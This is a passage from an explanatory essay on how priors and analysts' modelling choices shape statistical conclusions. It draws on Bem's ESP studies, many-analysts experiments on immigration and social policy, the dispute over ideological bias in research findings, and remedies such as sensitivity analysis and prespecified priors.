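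Bem and his co-authors had the better argument about the width of the prior on effect size, because an alternative hypothesis ought to resemble what its supporters believe. But the conclusion also depends on the prior probability that ESP exists. Wagenmakers and colleagues suggested 10⁻²⁰ as an illustration, since ESP conflicts with so much of what we know about physics. A Bayes factor of 13,669 in favor of ESP would raise that to only about 10⁻¹⁶. It would raise a prior probability of one in a million to about 1.3%.

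Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey objected to analyzing each experiment separately. They analyzed the experiments jointly and found Bayes factors for ESP of 1.6 with erotic pictures, 3.2 with neutral material and about 40 with other emotional material. They thought 40 was noteworthy but far too small to overcome reasonable doubt.

Wagenmakers and colleagues also suspected that Bem had explored his data and reported the analyses that happened to work. No prior on the size of the effect can correct for that, because the likelihood is calculated as if he would have reported the same test whatever the data looked like. New data were more useful than either prior. In 2012 Jeff Galak and three colleagues reported seven attempts to repeat Bem's experiments on memory, with 3,289 participants. The average effect was 0.04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

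### Many teams, one data set

Bem and his critics agreed about the test statistics, but analysts who start from the same raw data often disagree even about those. In one experiment, 29 teams used the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their estimates ranged from slightly negative to strongly positive. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes another experiment, in which 70 teams tested nine hypotheses on the same brain scans and no two teams prepared the scans in the same way.

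In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams of social scientists whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, with six questions about what governments should provide, and figures for each country's immigrant population and yearly net migration. They first reproduced a published study that had mostly found no effect. Each team then submitted a plan for its own preferred analysis before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author, so publication did not depend on finding an effect.

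The 71 teams that produced numerical results ran 1,253 models. A quarter of the estimates were negative and statistically significant, 17% were positive and statistically significant, and the rest did not differ significantly from zero. The teams reached 89 overall conclusions, because some judged the two measures of immigration separately. Of these conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common features of the analyses and the analysts, such as statistical method, expertise and attitudes to immigration. Together these explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

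Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, replied that the teams had tested several hypotheses, since immigration may affect support for pensions and support for unemployment benefits differently. He added that most estimates were close to zero, and that much of the variation was between models from the same team. The original study's estimates had been about as widely spread. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that hypotheses should be more precise, but said they had wanted to copy the usual situation in social science, where researchers have a loosely worded hypothesis and some data that might suit it.

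Engzell is right that the spread of the 1,253 estimates exaggerates the disagreement. But the teams' overall conclusions also differed, and readers of published research usually rely on those.

### Researchers' views of immigration

Borjas and Breznau (2026) reexamined the same experiment in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. Before the analysis, the participating researchers stated whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration, with the rest in between.

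Pro-immigration teams tended to find that immigration increases support for social policies, and anti-immigration teams tended to find that it reduces support. Their average estimates were 0.014 and −0.019 standard deviations, respectively, a difference of only 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the difference grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031.

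They traced about two thirds of the adjusted difference to combinations of five choices:

- whether to merge the survey questions into one score;
- whether to measure the immigrant population or yearly migration;
- whether to use a multilevel model for countries and years;
- whether to include every country;
- whether to include the 2016 survey.

Other participants rated the models without knowing who had built them or what results they had produced. On average, they rated the models from both committed groups lower than those from the moderate teams.

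Breznau's earlier paper had found no link between attitudes and results. The new paper attributes this to the earlier analysis having controlled for the teams' modelling choices. If attitudes affect estimates through those choices, controlling for them removes the effect. This is a good statistical argument, but it doesn't prove that the effect exists.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that researchers' ideology probably does not bias their findings. They report that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the bias hypothesis, and that the link between ideology and findings loses statistical significance once those estimates are included. The link also disappears if they use the weights and outcome measure from the 2022 paper.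 *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the comment, adds that the link appears only after adjusting for discipline, and that Borjas and Breznau's original paper does not explain why discipline should have hidden it. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

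A result that depends on how four teams are coded is weak evidence, whichever coding is better. Borjas and Breznau call their study exploratory and point out that nine anti-immigration teams are too few for a reliable comparison. The experiment is good evidence that analysts' choices change results, but it doesn't show how much their politics drive those choices.

### Modelling choices are not formal priors

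Even if Borjas and Breznau are right, the researchers' attitudes did not work like the priors in EOLIA. A reader can see a formal prior, replace it and repeat the calculation. The prior's influence also shrinks as the data grow. If the trial with an odds ratio of 0.70 had been a hundred times as large, the sceptical prior would have moved the estimate only to 0.703. A decision about which countries to include changes the data or the likelihood instead. The effect of that decision may not shrink with a larger sample, and readers may never learn that the analysts considered an alternative.

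Borjas and Breznau also measured what policy the researchers wanted, and their results barely changed when they adjusted for how strongly the researchers had believed the hypothesis beforehand. A Bayesian prior represents how strongly someone believes that immigration reduces support for social policies, not whether they want it to.

Modelling choices can dominate the result even when every analyst is openly Bayesian. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) notes that earlier Bayesian analyses of where the Covid virus came from reached widely different odds, and that most of the variation came from a few extremely large likelihood factors. Factors that large are sensitive to even a small chance of error. Suppose an analyst gives a piece of evidence a probability of 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.0005 under the other, a factor of 1,000. If there is a 5% chance that the second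 figure is wrong and should also be 0.5, the factor falls to about 20. An analyst who ignores that 5% can be far too confident with any reasonable prior.

### Remedies

Analysts can test whether a prior matters most directly with a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors. A useful version is to calculate how strong a prior would have to be to change the conclusion. In the trial with an odds ratio of 0.70, a sceptical prior would need to carry as much information as about 94 imagined deaths to bring the probability of benefit below 90%, and about 350 to bring it below 80%. Readers can then judge whether that much scepticism is justified.

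Röver and colleagues recommend choosing alternative priors that can be ranked by how much heterogeneity they favour. If one prior consistently favours larger values than another, its posterior will too. An analyst can therefore try one narrower and one wider prior and know roughly what those in between would give. A few alternatives chosen this way are more informative than a long list, because with enough priors, one will overturn almost any conclusion, and an analyst can pick whichever result they like. A sceptical prior with as much information as 10,000 deaths would reduce the probability of benefit in our trial to 57%, but that is not evidence about the drug.

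Analysts can also fix the prior before they see the data, which Röver and colleagues suggest would help them avoid suspicion of adjusting it afterwards. *bayprior* (2026) offers software for the justification and sensitivity analyses that the FDA's draft guidance requests. Prespecification prevents analysts from choosing a prior because of its result, but different analysts may still choose different ones. Breznau's teams all submitted their plans in advance and still disagreed.

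A prior based on evidence is easier to defend than one based on opinion. *Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review for health technology assessment, warns that personal priors tend to have predictable biases and asks analysts to state the evidence behind any prior they want others to take seriously. The neutron trial supports this advice, although the earlier trials had used different doses and the analysts had to judge how relevant those trials were.

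Whatever prior they prefer, analysts can also publish a reference analysis, which uses a standard prior so that readers can compare studies. A flat prior is the usual choice, but it makes weak evidence look strong, so also analysing the data with a standard sceptical prior is a useful check. Reporting the estimate and its standard error, such as an odds ratio of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.20, helps even more because readers can then apply their own prior with a pocket calculator.

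These remedies are harder to apply to modelling choices, because nobody can list all the reasonable models. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis, and 88% of them showed a link between attitudes and results that was significant at the 10% level. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions and found a significant link in only three, which were the original analysis and two close variants. Both pairs checked many alternatives, but they disagreed about which were reasonable.
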